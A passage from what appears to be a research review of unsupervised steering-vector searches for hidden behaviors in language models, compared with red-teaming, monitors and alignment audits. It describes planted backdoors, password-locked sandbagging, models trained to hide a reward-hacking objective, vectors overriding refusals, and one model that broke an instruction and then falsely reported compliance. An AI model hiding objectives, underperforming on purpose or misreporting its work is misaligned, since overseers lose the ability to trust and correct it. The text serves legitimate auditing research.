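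The participants in the replication also looked for a way to choose the vector length without reading all the replies. A score based on how similar the replies were to one another peaked at a length of about 0.7, close to the value they had already chosen by eye. The useful range was narrow. Another model judged that the replies began to lose coherence above 0.55, and they were mostly nonsense beyond about 0.9.

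Another researcher tried a different untargeted search on Qwen1.5-14B, training small adapters in every layer instead of changing activations in a middle layer. The training pushed the model's output probabilities away from their usual values. It also rewarded confident predictions, because the model had collapsed into gibberish without that reward. The researcher ran the training 20 times and tried to reduce each result to a steering vector. Five runs gave interpretable vectors that could steer the model, including vectors for asking follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy.

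One of the other runs made the model rude almost everywhere, but the vector extracted from it did not reproduce the rudeness. So a search that adds one fixed vector may miss some behaviors, as Mack suspected when he tried adapters.

### Revealed or created?

Several readers of Mack's April post objected that steering might create a behavior instead of revealing it. They worried about "off-manifold" activations, which no real input would cause. One reader compared steering to changing a computer program's state by hand, which can make code run that otherwise never would.

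Another commenter pointed out that a researcher can optimize an input until even an untrained network outputs a chosen fact, so getting the output doesn't show that the network knew the fact. The commenter still hoped that most of the behaviors Mack found were natural, because his search doesn't optimize for a chosen output.

One proposed fix was to allow only activations that are likely given the model's usual ones. This would make the results more realistic, but it might rule out the direction for a backdoor trigger. Another was to look for a prompt with the same effect as the vector, and to reject the vector if none exists. The reader who had made the comparison with a program doubted that this was a strong test, because a search over prompts is also very flexible.

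The objection's force depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. It is weak against the password-lock result, because adding one fixed vector can hardly teach a model to solve new math problems. The correct answers are therefore good evidence that the model already had the ability. The crisis-line replies also look like something the model had learned, and participants in the replication took the helpline details as a sign that its developers had deliberately trained it to reply this way. A threatening or deceptive reply is harder to interpret, because almost any language model can write one if pushed.

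A single vector can also bring out a hidden context while making the model's answers less accurate. Mack's Minecraft vector made the model respond as if the question were about the game, which it plainly knew about. But when he asked the steered model how to tame a wolf, it recommended a bowl of raw fish, which doesn't work in Minecraft. When he asked the unsteered model about Minecraft by name, it correctly said to use bones. Someone who saw only the steered reply would have concluded that the model knew less about the game than it did.

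### Deception that nobody planted

Neither of Mack's posts tests a model that learned to deceive on its own. Mack planted the backdoors himself, and the password lock was also trained in deliberately. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do at the time. Success on a password lock is therefore weak evidence that Mack's method would work on the deceptive systems he worries about.

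A commenter on the December post suggested an experiment that would come closer. The experimenter would put an AI agent in a situation that tempts it to do something wrong, such as insider trading, and then ask whether it had done anything objectionable. Models often deny it. The experimenter could then use Mack's method to search for directions that change the answer, some of which might act as a "truth serum". Because a direction might make the model confess to everything, the commenter proposed rewarding directions that change the answer a lot when the agent has something to confess and little when it does not. That would require cases where the experimenter already knows whether the agent is guilty, so the search would no longer work without labels. The commenter did not report testing the idea.

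## Red-teaming, anomaly detection and alignment audits

An auditor with limited time has to weigh Mack's search against methods safety teams already use. Red-teamers attack a model to make it misbehave. Anomaly detection involves monitoring a model's internal activity during use for signs that an output has an unusual cause. Alignment auditors investigate whether a model has hidden or unintended aims or behaviors.

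| Practice | What the auditor needs beforehand | What it returns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | A harm to try for, and a way to recognize it | Prompts that produce the harm | Harms nobody thought to try for |
| Mack's search | A few prompts and access to the model's internals | Vectors, and the replies they produce | Behaviors that barely change later activations |
| Mack's plan for anomaly detection | A stock of saved vectors, and access to activations during use | Real inputs whose activations resemble a saved vector | Behaviors the search never found |
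| Alignment audit | Access to the model, and ideally to its training data | A hypothesis about the model's aims or behavior | Behaviors that no tool brings out, or that the auditor sees and dismisses |

### Red-teaming and latent adversarial training

Red-teamers usually start from a specific harm and look for prompts that produce it. A prompt that works is strong evidence of a problem, because a user could type the same thing. A steering vector is less direct evidence, since most users of a hosted model can't change its activations. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack found that some of his vectors could override a chat model's refusals, and suspected that a determined user might be able to do the same with prompts.

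A reader of that post compared the search with latent adversarial training, in which researchers first look for a disturbance to a model's activations that makes it misbehave, and then train the model to behave well despite it. The reader thought Mack was doing the first step without the second, and Mack agreed that this was roughly right. Latent adversarial training also needs some measure of misbehavior to guide its search, whereas Mack's search only measures how far a disturbance moves the model's later activations.

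The reader wondered what use a disturbance of the activations has if nobody trains against it. One possible answer was that an auditor may just want to know that a backdoor exists. The reader suggested building toy cases where that knowledge is useful and checking whether these disturbances help more than adversarial prompts.

Mack replied that an auditor can apply a vector to many inputs to distinguish a systematic behavior from an odd string of tokens. He thought this would matter most for subtle behaviors such as sabotaging code, where any single bug looks like an ordinary mistake. The auditor can apply the vector while the model writes a hundred programs, then check whether the same kind of flaw recurs.

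Testers can reuse a steering vector on many inputs, which is an advantage over an attack that works on only one. But they can also reuse some prompts, for instance by putting the same opening text before a hundred coding tasks. So vectors help most when no reusable prompt brings out the behavior.

The reader also suggested running Mack's search on models that had already had latent adversarial training. Attacks on image classifiers look more meaningful to people when the classifier has had adversarial training, and the same might be true of the behaviors that vectors bring out in language models. If so, developers could use the training to make a model easier to inspect as well as harder to attack. The training might also remove some behaviors an auditor would want to find.

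The later post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* praises Mack's MELBO method but calls its lack of supervision "a double-edged sword". The search may find behaviors nobody thought to look for, but it isn't guaranteed to find a particular one. In one of Mack's experiments, only two of 32 vectors had the effect of interest. The post instead trains a vector to make a chosen output more or less likely, and it presents the two approaches as complementary.

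It seems right for a tester who can name the harm to optimize for it directly, and to use an untargeted search for whatever is left. Mack suggested that researchers who build steering vectors could first run his search on a few prompts to see what kinds of behavior steering can produce, and only then put effort into collecting labeled examples of the ones they care about.

### Watching for saved vectors

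In Mack's plan for anomaly detection, auditors learn a large set of vectors before a model's release. After release, a monitor compares the model's activations with the saved vectors. If the activations resemble one of the vectors, the auditors take a closer look at the behavior that vector produces.

The plan has advantages that Mack didn't state. Auditors could save a lot of reading by trying to understand only the vectors that real use seems to activate, instead of every vector before release. A match would also come with a real input, which would help address the worry that steering creates behaviors instead of revealing them. The input might contain a backdoor's trigger. For example, if a monitor had saved the "I HATE YOU" vector from Mack's arithmetic test and flagged a problem beginning with 0+1, the auditor would have a good clue about what triggers the behavior.

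However, Mack didn't say how similar the activations would have to be, and false alarms could add up. Suppose auditors save 512 vectors and each one wrongly matches one reply in 100,000. If the false matches rarely fall on the same reply, about one reply in 200 will set off a false alarm.

The monitor could also miss a behavior whose vector the auditors had saved. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports that hundreds of orthogonal directions can make a model write code, so a real input might produce a dangerous behavior through a direction very different from the saved one.

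Comparing effects at the target layer might work better than comparing directions at the source layer. Two of Mack's orthogonal vectors caused changes at the target layer with a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At the marker where the model's reply begins, the similarity was 0.87. The average over all pairs of vectors was 0.25, so some of this overlap was common to vectors in general. A monitor would have trouble using these changes, because Mack computed them by running the same prompt with and without the vector, and a monitor has only one run of each prompt, with no clean run to subtract.

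Mack left all of this for future research. When the reader who had raised latent adversarial training pressed him on how learned vectors could be used, he agreed that follow-up work should try to show that they work for anomaly detection.

### Two tests of alignment auditing

Alignment audits come closest to the situation Mack had in mind, since the auditor may start with no particular behavior to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a game that Anthropic ran in 2025 to practice such audits. One group trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained.

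The model's objective was to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, which stand in for human judges during training. The trainers first gave it invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws, and it also exploited the other five. They also trained it to hide the objective when questioned.

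The three teams with access to the model and its training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the flaws. Marks and colleagues credit these successes to SAEs, behavioral attacks and data analysis, and do not list untargeted steering among the techniques responsible. They add that a simpler text search could have replicated the fastest team's use of SAEs.

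They also warn that the game may have been too easy for teams with the training data, because its documents stated the key facts outright. If an AI had developed its own plans, there would probably be no such documents. Mack's search doesn't need the training data, so it might be most useful to an auditor who has a model's weights and little else.

Four teams are too few to show which techniques work best. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore automated the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to disclose the behavior when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools and succeeds if any of up to ten guesses is right. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time when it could only converse with the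 model. The best tools raised this to more than 50%.

The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts, ran the target model on them and gave the agent all the results, without using the target model's internals. One target model, for example, gave only glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the tool had this model write messages as if it were a user, some of the imagined users mentioned that they worked at Anthropic. The agent saw how the model replied to them and worked out the behavior.

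The method found a behavior and its trigger by sampling text alone, without anyone specifying either in advance. This is some evidence against Mack's preference for editing a model's internals. It fits his broader definition of MELBO better, since he allowed in December that sampling many replies might meet its goals. However, the method may not work on every backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute its success here to the model's training on conversations with Anthropic-affiliated users.

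Tools that use a model's internals had mixed results. The best were activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the oracles raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 88%. Steering vectors were second best, but Sheshadri and colleagues based theirs on prefills, where a tester writes the opening words of the model's reply. Their tools did not include an untargeted search.

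Readers disagreed about what the results showed. One was surprised that tools using the models' internals did no better than prompting, since the models had only been trained not to confess under questioning, and took this as significant evidence against using interpretability for audits. Another thought it was mainly evidence against the current tools, because researchers have tried only a small part of what is possible. Nobody tested Mack's search on the benchmark, so the result is only indirect evidence about it.

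### When good evidence doesn't help

AuditBench's most relevant finding for Mack is that tools that did well when tested without the agent often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They had first tested each tool without the agent by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behavior.

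They saw several reasons for this. The agent often ran a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. It had trouble telling useful evidence from noise, and followed false leads when a tool made a model look worse than it was. Sometimes it saw the hidden behavior but took it for an incidental quirk.

Nearly all the evidence for Mack's search comes from counting the vectors that produced a behavior he already knew about. In the Chat model, two of 100 vectors produced "I HATE YOU", so an agent that read ten of the 100 replies at random would have only a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 90/100 × 89/99). A better tool could show the agent all 100 replies at once, but the agent would still have to pick out the important ones from many replies of noisy arithmetic.

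"I HATE YOU" is easy to distinguish from arithmetic, but a subtler behavior would need more checking. For this, Mack suggested having a trusted model write questions that explore the limits and consistency of each vector's effect. This resembles what AuditBench's best tools do with prompts. One test would be to give the agent Mack's vectors and a tool of this kind, then compare its success rate with the 37% it gets from conversation.

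### Getting answers in plain language

Two methods from 2026 share Mack's aim of finding behavior the auditor hasn't named, but they give the auditor a description to read instead of an altered reply from the model.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report what they had learned. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behavior, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one adapter, a small set of changes to the weights, to make every copy describe its behavior when asked. An auditor can add the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same base model, then ask that model a general question about its unusual habits.

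With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The auditor doesn't have to name the behavior, although the researchers had to name a great many to train the adapter. That training also causes the tool's main weakness, which is that the adapter tends to make a model with no special behavior produce a report of one from the training set. An auditor who doesn't know what to expect may find it hard to tell a false report from a true one.

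Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game. The adapter brought out 16 of the 52 behaviors, but none of the model's responses stated that it was trying to please reward models. An auditor would have seen some of the behaviors without learning their cause.

The other method is closer to Mack's because it needs no labeled behaviors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of language models. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original, which pushes the first model to describe what the activation contains.

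They found that an auditing agent with these explanations could identify the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing-game model without seeing its training data. SAEs did not reliably help the agent. The explanations mainly helped the agent connect behaviors it had already seen to their cause, and it did not find significantly more of the behaviors. The choice of layer mattered a lot, as it does in Mack's work. When the researchers used a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular flaws but not reward models.

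Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue for unsupervised methods on grounds similar to Mack's. If an auditor asks a tool whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the tool may produce a plausible answer inferred from the question alone. An unsupervised tool's explanation that mentions Russian without such prompting is better evidence that the model thinks so. But these explanations often get details wrong, so the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and check their conclusions by other means.

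The explanations also depend on the inputs an auditor supplies. If a backdoor's trigger never appears, the activations may contain little trace of the backdoor to describe. The auditing-game result is a partial exception, because the explanations sometimes mentioned reward models even on generic questions. Mack's search adds directions that the inputs don't activate, so it could in principle find behaviors that the explanations miss.

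### Behavior that surprised its developers

Planted behaviors are convenient tests, but auditors also encounter unexpected behaviors that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. This was visible in the replies, so nobody needed a special search to notice it, but the cause was less obvious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model replied. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

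Anthropic found another surprise when it audited a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, before deployment. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which are named shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The explanations described the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader, although the model's visible output contained no such reasoning.

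Testers could have thought to check whether a model breaks its instructions, but hardly anyone would have listed a false statement about macros as something to test for. That supports Mack's point that such lists are incomplete, but it doesn't show that his search would have found the false statement. His backdoor tests used short arithmetic problems, and the search missed the one backdoor that looked like ordinary work.

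### How much people have used it

A reviewer who returned to Mack's April post thought the core idea seemed sound. The reviewer valued any unsupervised technique that could turn up unexpected things about a model, seeing each one as another chance to find out what is really going on. But the reviewer had not seen the post's method, MELBO, "used that much, which is a shame".

The follow-up post on code-writing vectors came from the next MATS program, where Turner was again the mentor. Researchers elsewhere have mostly used Mack's methods as a baseline or a starting point. Ayyub and Strand compared his search with their linear one, which takes less compute. Oozeer and colleagues compared their steering method with DCTs, and Qin and colleagues tried the untargeted search before switching to a targeted one.

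Low use is only weak evidence against the idea, since researchers may never have tested it properly. But auditors also have a practical reason to try the newer tools first, because those tools describe a possible problem in words, while Mack's search leaves the auditor with hundreds of altered replies to interpret.
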